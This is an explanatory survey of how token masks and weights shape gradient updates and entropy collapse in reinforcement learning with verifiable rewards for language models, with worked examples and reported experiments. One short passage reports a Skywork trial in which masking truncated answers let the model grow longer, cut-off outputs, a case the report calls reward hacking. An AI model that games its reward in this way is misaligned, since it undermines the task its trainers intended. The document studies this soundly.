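# Masking and reweighting individual tokens in reinforcement learning of language models

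## How a reward reaches each token, and where a mask or weight enters

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, most often mathematics and code. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make right answers more likely. An answer can contain thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces one at a time), but the program returns a single mark for the whole answer. The standard algorithms apply that mark equally to every token.

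Since 2025, researchers have published many methods that treat tokens unequally. Some drop tokens from the update and others count them for more or less, depending on how likely the token was, how uncertain the model was at that point, or whether the answer earned a reward. These methods usually aim to stop the model's outputs from becoming alike too early in training. Despite the many papers, researchers have not settled how well the methods do this or how they affect what the model learns from the reward.

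### From one mark to one advantage

At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits are divided by a temperature, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, while lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens. The sampler draws a token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the draw is random, the model can give different answers to the same question, and the training method depends on those differences.

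The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned model of human preferences with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward to answers verified as correct and zero to all others. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that several later papers use as their baseline, assigns +1 to correct answers and −1 to incorrect ones.

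A mark means little without a standard of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work on token masks, gets one by sampling several answers to the same question and scoring each against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives an example in which four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each wrong answer's −0.58, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when right answers are rarer. Using rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 leaves the advantages unchanged, because dividing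 by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale. If all four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

GRPO then copies $A_i$ onto every token of answer $i$. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the tokens in the detour get the same credit as those in the step that solved the problem.

### The update as a sum over tokens

Each update moves the model's parameters along a sum with one term per token:

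$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_i\sum_t \; w_{i,t}\; c_{i,t}\; r_{i,t}\; A_i\; \nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t})$$

$L$ is the total number of tokens and $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$. When every weight $w$ is one, this is GRPO's gradient as given in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts an explicit token weight in front.

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction that makes the sampled token more likely in its context. Each token's update also changes the logits of the candidates that the model did not sample. Suppose the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and samples the second, in an answer with advantage +1. If each logit could change independently, a small step would change the three logits in proportion to −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1. An advantage of −1 would reverse all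 three signs.

The factor $r$ is the importance ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Generating answers is slow, so trainers often take several updates from one batch. At the first update the two models are the same, so the ratio is 1. They drift apart with later updates, and the size of the drift is the off-policy degree. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) counts the updates per batch as the number of questions in the batch divided by the number in each mini-batch, times the number of passes over the data. For example, one pass over a batch of 64 questions in mini-batches of 16 gives four updates.

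Clipping sets the factor $c$ to 0 or 1, so plain GRPO already includes a token mask. With the common clipping width of 0.2, $c$ is 0 when the advantage is positive and the ratio exceeds 1.2, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 0.8. For example, if a token in a rewarded answer had a probability of 0.50, it stops contributing once the current model gives it more than 0.60. It still contributes if its probability has fallen to 0.30, because clipping blocks only further movement in the direction the reward favours.

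Dividing by $L$ also weights tokens. The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. *DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens have the same weight regardless of answer length, and longer answers have more influence on the update.

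### Masks, weights and other edits

A mask sets $w$ to zero for the tokens it selects. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 20% of tokens at which the model was most uncertain. Clip-Cov, described in the *Recipe* documentation page (2025) of the open-source training library verl, masks far fewer tokens. It targets those with a high covariance between log-probability and advantage, roughly those where both are well above average or both well below. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the loss is the ratio times the advantage for ordinary tokens, and zero for a few tokens chosen at random from those whose covariance lies in a set band. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares Clip-Cov with a control that masks the same proportion of tokens, chosen at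 random from rewarded answers.

A mask can also cover a whole answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a trial that masked answers cut off at the length limit, since they might have turned out correct if allowed to finish. Accuracy on finished answers rose, but the share of cut-off answers also rose and overall training accuracy fell, because running over the limit no longer carried a penalty. The report calls this a form of reward hacking. *DAPO* reports that a similar filter raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 points, so the effect depends on the rest of the set-up.

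A nonzero weight keeps the token in the update and changes how much it contributes. As long as the weight is positive, training still makes rewarded tokens more likely and penalised ones less likely. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an example of a three-token answer, with tokens ranging from one where the model had a clear favourite to one where its top two candidates were nearly tied. If the answer is rewarded, their raw weights are 1, 2 and 4. Dividing by the mean gives 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71, and each of these multiplies the shared advantage. If the answer is penalised, the order reverses, so the token with the clear favourite is penalised most. The division leaves the answer's average advantage unchanged, but the answer's share of the gradient can still change because some tokens have larger gradients than others and clipping removes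 some tokens' gradients altogether.

Other methods change $A_i$ itself. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term based on the model's uncertainty at each token. Adding a term $b$ is often equivalent to applying a weight, because $A + b = A(1 + b/A)$. But when the answer was wrong, a bonus larger than the penalty turns a penalised token into a rewarded one, which no positive weight can do, so methods of this kind need a cap on the bonus.

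For the selected tokens, KL-Cov keeps the ratio-times-advantage term and subtracts a penalty on the divergence between the old next-token distribution and the current one. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance. At the first update on a batch, the two distributions are identical and the penalty has zero gradient, so KL-Cov would have no effect with only one update per batch.

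### Entropy belongs to the position, surprisal to the token

Many of these rules rely on a measure of uncertainty, and two measures are easy to confuse. The entropy of a position is the spread of the whole next-token distribution there:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \ln \pi_v$$

The surprisal of a sampled token $a$ is $-\ln \pi_a$. Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible draws, so the surprisal of a single draw can differ widely from it.

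Suppose that at one position, one candidate has probability 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 2.65 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), but half the time the sampler draws the most likely candidate, whose surprisal is only 0.69 nats. At a second position, one candidate has probability 0.999 and the only other has 0.001. The entropy is about 0.008 nats, but when the sampler draws the less likely candidate, its surprisal is 6.9 nats. A rule that selects by entropy and a rule that selects by surprisal would treat these two tokens in opposite ways.

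Entropy varies widely across positions in real text. Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens of reasoning from the model Qwen3-8B on AIME questions. About half the tokens were at positions with entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were at positions above 0.672. They call the tokens in that upper fifth forking tokens, because the reasoning could go several ways from there. But entropy can also be high without a real fork, when a clear favourite is followed by a long, flat tail of unlikely candidates. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports entropies mostly between 1.5 and 4.8 nats in randomly generated distributions whose top two candidates differed in probability by 0.3 to 0.4. These distributions did not come from a language model, so they show that the mismatch can occur, but not how often it does.

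Policy entropy, which most papers plot, is the average of position entropy over the tokens of sampled answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) splits it into the entropy within right answers and the entropy within wrong ones, each weighted by how often that kind occurs. Suppose entropy averages 0.3 in right answers and 0.7 in wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. Policy entropy is then 0.5. If the model improves to 90% right and nothing else changes, policy entropy drops to 0.34, though the right answers are as varied as before. Policy entropy can therefore fall just because the model is right more often.

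### Entropy collapse

Practitioners worry about entropy collapse, a fast fall in policy entropy towards zero. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with plain GRPO, entropy dropped quickly and the answers in some groups were nearly identical.

This is a particular problem for GRPO, because advantages are nonzero only when answers to the same question get different marks. If the model gets a question right half the time, the chance that sixteen independent attempts all get the same mark is about 1 in 33,000. If the attempts are near copies of one another, they almost always get the same mark, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the sum. Training keeps using computation, but the model learns less and less from it. Unanimous groups can also occur in healthy training. At 95% accuracy, sixteen independent attempts are all correct 44% of the time. Verma recommends logging the share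 of unanimous groups, split into all right and all wrong, and recounts nearly stopping a healthy run in which 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss because the questions were hard. The model was learning from the remaining steps.

verl gives a formula for the link between entropy and performance, $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, under which performance cannot pass $b - a$ once entropy runs out. A fitted curve cannot show which of the two drives the other. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* comes closer with an experiment. With one update per batch, entropy declined gradually and test scores kept rising. With two or four it fell to very small values within a few steps, and scores stopped improving consistently. But extra updates also mean training on staler answers, and the report itself suspects that the stale data did most of the damage.

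A loss of variety may not show up in an ordinary test score. Papers in this field report avg@k, the average accuracy over $k$ samples per question, and pass@k, the share of questions that at least one of $k$ samples solves. On a two-question test with four samples per question, a model that solves one question every time and the other never has an avg@4 of 50% and a pass@4 of 50%. A model that solves each question in two of the four samples has the same avg@4 but a pass@4 of 100%.

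The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* shows why people look beyond two simpler remedies, an entropy bonus and a higher sampling temperature. The bonus, which rewards uncertainty at every position, improved test scores at a coefficient of 0.005 in one set of runs, but in another it made entropy rise sharply until the model broke down. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 gave training a higher starting entropy and a better early signal, but entropy still eventually converged.

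Token-level methods act on chosen terms of the sum, and they differ first of all in how they choose.

| Tokens selected by | Example |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the position | Wang and colleagues train on the top fifth only |
| Probability of the sampled token | Rules that damp or drop very unlikely tokens |
| Importance ratio | Clipping; *DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 |
| Sign of the advantage | The random mask on rewarded answers in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* |
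| Probability and advantage together | Clip-Cov and KL-Cov; Luo and colleagues add weight to unlikely tokens in rewarded answers |
| Estimated change in entropy, from all four properties | Hao and colleagues reduce the weight of tokens with a large estimated change |

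## Which token updates raise entropy and which lower it

Rewarding a token that is already the most likely lowers entropy by concentrating the distribution on it, whereas rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy by taking probability from the most likely one and spreading the distribution out. Penalties have the opposite effects. Three groups have derived the same formula for how much updating one token changes entropy: Luo and colleagues; Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*; and Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The formula helps explain why entropy tends to fall in ordinary training.

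### From one update to a change in entropy

Take again the position where three candidates have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.802 nats. The model samples token $a$, the answer earns advantage $A$, and a small step of size $\eta$ changes each logit $z_v$ by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[v=a] - \pi_v)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=a]$ is one for the sampled token and zero for the others. For the second candidate and an advantage of +1, the changes are again −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1 times $\eta$.

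Entropy responds to each logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = \pi_v(-\ln \pi_v - H)$$

The bracket is the candidate's surprisal minus the average surprisal. Raising a logit therefore raises entropy if the candidate is more surprising than average and lowers it if it is less surprising. Here the three rates are −0.312, +0.162 and +0.150. They sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

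Multiplying each logit's change by its rate gives 0.218, 0.129 and −0.015, so entropy rises by 0.332 per unit of step size. Most of the rise comes from lowering the most likely token's logit, and less from raising the sampled token's. A step of 0.01 changes the probabilities to about 0.697, 0.202 and 0.100 and raises entropy from 0.8018 to 0.8051, which matches the estimate.

For a sampled token with probability $p$, the general result is

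$$\frac{dH}{d\eta} = -A\,\Phi(p), \qquad \Phi(p) = p(\ln p + H) - S_2, \qquad S_2 = \sum_v \pi_v^2(\ln \pi_v + H)$$

The term $p(\ln p + H)$ comes from the extra logit increase that only the sampled token receives. $S_2$ comes from the $-\pi_v$ part of the update, which applies to every candidate and is the same whichever one the model samples. With a positive advantage, this part lowers the likeliest candidate's logit most, which flattens the distribution. Luo and colleagues prove that $S_2$ is positive unless all candidates are equally likely. In the example, $S_2$ is 0.171, and $\Phi$ is 0.141 for the likeliest candidate, −0.332 for the second and −0.321 for the third.

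The formula describes the first update on a batch. At later updates the importance ratio multiplies the effect, and a clipped token contributes nothing.

### The four cases

The sign of $\Phi$ depends on how likely the token was. At $p = e^{-H}$ the token's surprisal equals the average, so the first term is zero and $\Phi$ is $-S_2$, which is negative. $\Phi$ is also negative at lower probabilities, where the first term is negative too. As $p$ increases from $e^{-H}$ to 1, $\Phi$ rises steadily to $H - S_2$, which is positive. $\Phi$ therefore crosses zero exactly once, at a threshold $p^*$ above $e^{-H}$. In the example, $e^{-H}$ is 0.449 and $p^*$ is about 0.597.

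If "likely" means above $p^*$ and "unlikely" means below it, the sign of the advantage completes the four cases:

| | Rewarded | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Reinforcing an unlikely token with a positive advantage raises entropy. Part (ii) of Corollary 3.3 in the main text of Luo and colleagues has a misprint that makes this advantage negative, but the proof in the appendix has the correct sign.

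Penalising an unlikely token tends to lower entropy because it shifts probability towards the most likely token. Penalising the 0.1 candidate changes the three logits in proportion to +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9, so the most likely candidate's logit rises the most.

$\Phi$ is lowest at $p = e^{-(H+1)}$, which is 0.165 in the example, and returns towards $-S_2$ as the token becomes rarer, so the rarest tokens do not have the largest effects. The size of the effect also depends on the position. Where one candidate has probability 0.999 and the other 0.001, an update on the likely one changes entropy by about 0.00001 per unit step, and an update on the unlikely one changes it by about 0.014. Both changes are small compared with those at the three-candidate position.

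*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different four-way split, dividing tokens by the sign of the reward and the entropy of the position. In its experiments, entropy collapsed when training used only rewarded tokens at low-entropy positions. This fits the table, because the sampled token at such a position is nearly always the likely one. At high-entropy positions, the split does not determine whether an update raises or lowers entropy, because the sampled token's probability could be above or below $p^*$.

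### Ten samples from one position

To see how the cases combine, suppose ten answers to one question all reach the three-candidate position. Seven continue with the most likely candidate, and five of those are correct. Two continue with the second, and one of those is correct. One continues with the third and is wrong. Six of the ten answers are correct, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.816 and each wrong one −1.225.

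| Sampled token and result | Count | Effect of each on entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, right | 5 | −0.115 | −0.575 |
| 0.7, wrong | 2 | +0.172 | +0.345 |
| 0.2, right | 1 | +0.271 | +0.271 |
| 0.2, wrong | 1 | −0.407 | −0.407 |
| 0.1, wrong | 1 | −0.393 | −0.393 |

The total is −0.759, or −0.076 per token for a unit step. The update makes the model more certain, even though most responses in the group were correct and a correct one included an unlikely token.

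Masking a token removes its row from the total, but the mean still divides by ten. Masking the two unlikely penalised tokens changes the mean to +0.004, so entropy barely rises. Masking the five likely rewarded tokens changes it to −0.018, so entropy still falls, but more slowly. The first mask covers fewer tokens but has the larger effect, because each unlikely token moves entropy more and because wrong answers have the larger advantage in magnitude in this group. Masking the unlikely rewarded token or the two likely penalised tokens makes entropy fall faster, with means of −0.103 and −0.110 respectively.

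### Why the effects cancel, and why entropy falls anyway

A common explanation of entropy collapse starts from frequency. The model samples likely tokens more often, rewards on them lower entropy, and so the falls outnumber the rises. Both Luo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use this argument. It cannot be the whole explanation, because unlikely tokens have larger effects that make up for their rarity exactly:

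$$\sum_v \pi_v\,\Phi(\pi_v) = 0$$

In the ten samples, the seven contributions of 0.141 total 0.987, which cancels the 0.985 from the other three (two of 0.332 and one of 0.321), except for rounding. If every answer had the same advantage, positive or negative, entropy would not change to first order. The same holds on average if advantages vary independently of which token the model chose. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked this cancellation in a real training batch and found that the average of $\Phi$ over tokens was close to zero, three orders of magnitude smaller than the average of its first term alone.

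Because $\Phi$ averages zero, the mean entropy change per token equals minus the covariance between $A$ and $\Phi$. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so entropy falls when likely tokens have higher advantages than unlikely ones. In the example, the most likely candidate led to a right answer 71% of the time, the second 50% and the third never. Wang, Xie and colleagues tracked this covariance during training and found that its entropy-lowering swings were larger than its entropy-raising ones. They interpret this to mean that models tend to get answers right with safe, likely tokens, while exploratory choices fail more often.

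On this account, some loss of entropy is a normal result of learning. If a model's most probable choices are usually correct, training that rewards correctness will make it more certain. The formula does not distinguish this from a harmful collapse, in which the model drops alternatives it would have needed later.

The link between entropy and covariance appeared earlier in Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. For a given context $s$ they obtain

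$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a|s),\; \pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

This is the same result averaged over all the tokens the model might have sampled. The average advantages of the three candidates in the example are +0.233, −0.204 and −1.225, and putting them into the covariance gives −0.076 again.

The derivation assumes that each pair of context and token has an independent logit, as in a lookup table, and that steps are small. It also requires an advantage for every candidate token, including those the model did not sample. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that GRPO does not provide these values.

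To test the formula, Cui and colleagues treated each whole answer as a single action and trained Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch. They computed the covariance within each question's group of answers, using log-probabilities averaged over the answer's length, and then averaged it over questions. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, both large early in training and smaller later, and the covariance stayed positive. It was also higher on easier questions, where the model's confident choices were more often right. The similar decline of the two curves is weaker evidence for the formula than a step-by-step correlation would be, though Cui and colleagues call the match exact in their abstract.

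In training, Cui and colleagues replace the formula with a score for each sampled token. They subtract the batch averages from the token's log-probability and advantage, then multiply the two differences. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov select tokens by this score. The score follows a related formula for natural policy gradient, a different update rule, in which the factor $\pi(a|s)$ does not appear in the covariance.

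### How small a weight can reverse the trend

Masks are a blunt way to change the balance. Luo and colleagues ask instead how much extra weight $W$ the unlikely-rewarded tokens would need before entropy stopped falling. Let $\Lambda$ be the sum of $A\Phi$ over all tokens in the batch, and $\Gamma$ the sum of $A|\Phi|$ over the unlikely-rewarded ones. Entropy rises once $W$ exceeds

$$W^* = 1 + \frac{\Lambda}{\Gamma}$$

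In the ten-sample batch, $\Lambda$ is 0.759 and $\Gamma$ is 0.271, so the critical weight for the single unlikely rewarded token is 3.80.

Luo and colleagues argue that the critical weight is only slightly above one in large batches of long answers, a property they call near-criticality. Large positive and negative effects nearly cancel in $\Lambda$, whereas every term in $\Gamma$ is positive. As answers get longer, $\Gamma$ therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while $\Lambda$ does not.

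The critical weight in the example is as large as 3.80 because the batch consists entirely of one decisive position. Suppose the answers pass through 99 more positions with the same three probabilities, but the choice at these positions doesn't affect the result. On average, each adds 0.483 to $\Gamma$ and nothing to $\Lambda$, because its effects on $\Lambda$ cancel. The critical weight then drops to about 1.016. With 999 such positions, it is about 1.0016.

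The proof that $W^* - 1$ shrinks in proportion to one over the answer length $T$ rests on these assumptions, along with a batch large enough for random variation to average out:

- Changing any one token shifts the expected advantage by at most a constant divided by $T$.
- The typical size of an advantage does not shrink to zero.
- Rewarded tokens with at least average surprisal make up a fixed share of the batch, and their average value of $A$ times $S_2$ stays above a fixed minimum.
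- The total size of all entropy effects grows no faster than the number of tokens.

The assumption about single tokens is the most doubtful. It rules out a decisive token in a long answer, such as a choice of method that determines whether the solution can work, but research on forking tokens is based on the premise that such choices exist. The extended example shows that a few decisive positions among thousands would still leave the critical weight low, but the proof does not cover this case. Fewer positions help than the answer length suggests, because the many positions with almost no entropy add almost nothing to $\Gamma$.

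The assumption about surprising rewarded tokens becomes harder to satisfy as entropy falls. Luo and colleagues describe a loop in which the model becomes more certain and samples fewer unlikely tokens, $\Gamma$ shrinks, and the critical weight needed to reverse the fall rises. They assume this rise rather than derive it, but if it does happen, a small correction would work better early than after a collapse.

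Their experiments support the practical claim for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Giving the most surprising tokens in rewarded answers a weight of 1.01 slowed the decay of entropy, a weight of 1.05 made entropy grow steadily, and 2.0 drove it up until training diverged. The covariance scores of Cui and colleagues also suggest a narrow balance between updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it. At the first training step, the scores averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 0.152 over the top half, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.654, so they supplied roughly two-fifths of the net covariance.

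### A simpler estimate with a different threshold

Hao and colleagues estimate the effect of a token's update, again for the first update on a batch, as proportional to

$$-A\,p(1-p)(\ln p + H)$$

The sign of this expression changes at $p = e^{-H}$ rather than at the higher threshold $p^*$. The thresholds differ because Hao and colleagues count only the change in the sampled token's own logit, which is $\eta A(1-p)$, and neglect the changes in all the others. Wang, Xie and colleagues derive both versions. Changing one logit gives the threshold $e^{-H}$, and changing all of them, as GRPO does, introduces the baseline $S_2$.

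The two estimates agree on direction for most tokens but disagree for tokens with probabilities between the thresholds $e^{-H}$ and $p^*$. For a position with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, these thresholds are 0.389 and about 0.44. If the 0.4 candidate is rewarded, the simpler estimate predicts that entropy falls by 0.006 per unit step, while the full formula predicts that it rises by 0.042. When two plausible candidates are nearly tied, their probabilities can easily fall in this range.

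Leaving out the other logits also makes the effects look smaller and breaks the exact cancellation. For the ten-sample batch, the simpler estimate gives a mean entropy change of −0.037, half the full value. With unlikely penalised tokens masked, it gives −0.005, while the full formula gives +0.004. Such errors may be tolerable in a method that only ranks tokens by the size of their effect, but they matter when judging whether a mask completely stops entropy from falling.

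The simplification still tracks entropy change much better than the covariance score does. Hao and colleagues compared both with the measured entropy change of tokens during GRPO training on three models. The Spearman correlation measures how well an estimate ranks the tokens by entropy change, and the Pearson correlation measures how closely the estimate and the measured change follow a straight line.

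| Model | Spearman, simpler estimate | Spearman, covariance | Pearson, simpler estimate | Pearson, covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Hao and colleagues attribute the failure of the covariance estimate to its assumption that entropy is uniform across the questions in a batch. The per-token score does compare each log-probability with a batch-wide average, even though what counts as likely depends on the position. A token with probability 0.4 is the most likely choice at a very open position but a surprising one at a nearly settled position. The similar curves that Cui and colleagues found are consistent with this, because a quantity can follow the average trend and still be a poor guide to individual tokens.

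Hao and colleagues also report squared errors of 0.0004 to 0.0008 for their estimate, against 0.29 to 5.37 for the covariance, and call their estimate exceptionally precise. The correlations are a better guide because squared error also depends on the estimate's units. A Pearson correlation near 0.4 means that a straight-line fit accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in entropy change.

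### What happens when training isolates the cases

Hao and colleagues tested each of the four cases with a separate intervention. They counted a token as likely if its probability was above 0.8 and unlikely if it was below 0.2. For the two cases that should lower entropy, they masked a random 10% of the tokens. For the two that should raise it, they doubled the weight of a random 10%. All four interventions raised entropy above that of plain GRPO.

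They then varied the share from 5% to 20% and also reversed the interventions, strengthening the entropy-lowering cases and masking the entropy-raising ones. The reversed runs used GRPO with the upper clipping limit raised to 1.28, which starts with higher entropy and so leaves more room for it to fall. Entropy moved in the predicted direction each time, and further when the share was larger. They omitted one run, which doubled the weight on 20% of the unlikely tokens that were rewarded, because its entropy became excessively high. The experiments leave out probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, so they test the cases where the signs are clearest and largely avoid the range where the two thresholds disagree.

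Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested the middle range. At each position, they split tokens by whether their probability was above or below $e^{-H}$, then trained Qwen2.5 models on one group at a time. In rewarded answers, training only on tokens above the threshold lowered entropy, and training only on those below it raised entropy. Both effects reversed in penalised answers. Masking the tokens above the threshold in rewarded answers made entropy rise uncontrollably.

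The formula fits less well with experiments that train on rewarded and penalised tokens separately. In the ten-sample batch, the rewarded tokens on their own lower entropy by 0.303 in total and the penalised ones by 0.455. Both must lower it whenever right answers tend to contain likelier tokens, because wrong answers then tend to contain less likely ones. Yet when Hao and colleagues trained on rewarded answers only, entropy collapsed, and when they trained on penalised answers only, it stayed high. Training on penalised tokens also preserved more entropy than training on rewarded ones in experiments by He and colleagues.

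Clipping may account for part of the gap. Hao and colleagues generate answers to 512 questions per batch and update on 32 at a time, which makes sixteen updates per batch. An unlikely token's importance ratio changes quickly, so clipping soon stops penalties on unlikely tokens. Penalties on likely tokens continue for longer, and these raise entropy.

Shared parameters are another possible cause. The derivations all treat the logits at one position as if training could adjust them independently, but an update to the model's weights also moves the logits at every other position. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that no rigorous theory of these interactions exists. They argue that first-order effects dominate because learning rates are around one in a million. But the learning rate sets the step size for the weights, and small changes to billions of weights can add up to a much larger change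 in a logit. An update also changes which contexts the model reaches, and policy entropy is an average over those contexts. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a token's local effect more reliably than how entropy changes over a whole training run.

Zhang and colleagues used the full formula to sort updates into those that raise entropy and those that lower it, then trained on one kind at a time. With only the entropy-raising updates, entropy held steady or grew, but the model earned less reward. With only the entropy-lowering updates, reward improved quickly at first, but entropy then shrank and later exploration suffered. A mask that removes every entropy-lowering update would therefore also remove much of what teaches the model to answer correctly. The entropy-raising updates fell more often on connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first", and the entropy-lowering ones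 on words such as "find", "product" and "final".

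## Training on, or boosting, the positions where the model is uncertain

The four cases depend on which token the model sampled and on whether the answer received a reward. A simpler family of rules selects or weights tokens by the entropy at their position. The idea is that an answer succeeds or fails at a few places where the reasoning could go several ways, so the update should concentrate there.

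### The 80/20 mask

Wang and colleagues based their mask on the skewed entropy distribution described earlier, in which only a fifth of tokens were at positions with entropy above 0.672. Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect or open steps of an argument, such as "however", "because", "thus" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions, which the preceding text largely determines.

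They first tested how much the uncertain positions matter without any training, by using different sampling temperatures for positions with entropy above and below 0.672. On AIME questions from 2024 and 2025, lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the uncertain positions worked far better than raising it at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense. More random sampling therefore helps at some positions and hurts at others, but a sampling test cannot show which positions a model should be trained on.

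The training rule sets each token's weight to

$$w_{i,t} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H_{i,t} \ge \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with the threshold $\tau$ chosen in each batch so that 20% of its tokens pass. The rest of the recipe is *DAPO*, including the raised clipping limit of 1.28. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 maths problems, with sixteen updates per batch, and compared the mask with updates on all tokens. Accuracy is avg@16, in per cent.

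| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens → top 20% | AIME 2025 | Average of six maths tests | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| 14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| 32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The gain was largest for the largest model, which Wang and colleagues attribute to small models lacking the capacity to benefit from exploration. Answers also became longer in every case, which may account for some of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues raised the length limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training the 32B model, its AIME 2024 score rose again, to 68.1. The masked 32B model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although it had trained only on maths. On Llama-3.1-8B, the masked version also scored higher, but both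 versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues give the result little weight.

They then varied the share of tokens they trained on. On the 8B model, keeping 10%, 20% or 50% made little difference to accuracy. On the two larger models, keeping 10% did slightly worse than keeping 20%, and using all tokens did clearly worse. Policy entropy was higher with 20% than with 10%, 50% or 100%, from early in training until accuracy levelled off. When they trained the 8B model only on the other 80% of tokens, accuracy dropped substantially and entropy was much lower.

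The discarded 80% of tokens contribute less than 80% of the update. When the model samples a candidate with probability 0.999, the token's gradient with respect to the logits has a length of about 0.0014. When it samples the second candidate at the position with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the length is 1.07. The model is nearly certain at about half of all tokens, so dropping those removes very little of the update.

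In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an 8B model trained on a random 20% of tokens reached 42.6% accuracy, nearly matching the 43.6% it reached with all of them. The 8B result of Wang and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that forking tokens are especially useful for training. Better evidence is that their mask beat full training on larger models and that training on only the other 80% of tokens failed, though other groups have had mixed results when rerunning the mask.

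### Adding entropy to the advantage

*Reasoning with Exploration* keeps every token and adds a capped entropy term to its advantage:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i + \min\left(\alpha H_{i,t},\; \frac{|A_i|}{\kappa}\right)$$

The experiments set $\kappa$ to 2, and $\alpha$ to 0.4 for GRPO. If a token's advantage is +1, it becomes 1.004 at a position with entropy 0.01, 1.27 at entropy 0.672, and the maximum of 1.5 at entropy 1.25 or above. If the advantage is −1, it becomes −0.996, −0.73 and −0.5 at the same positions. The term strengthens rewards and softens penalties where the model was uncertain. Because the trainer treats the entropy as a fixed number, the term doesn't reward the model for becoming more uncertain, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus does.

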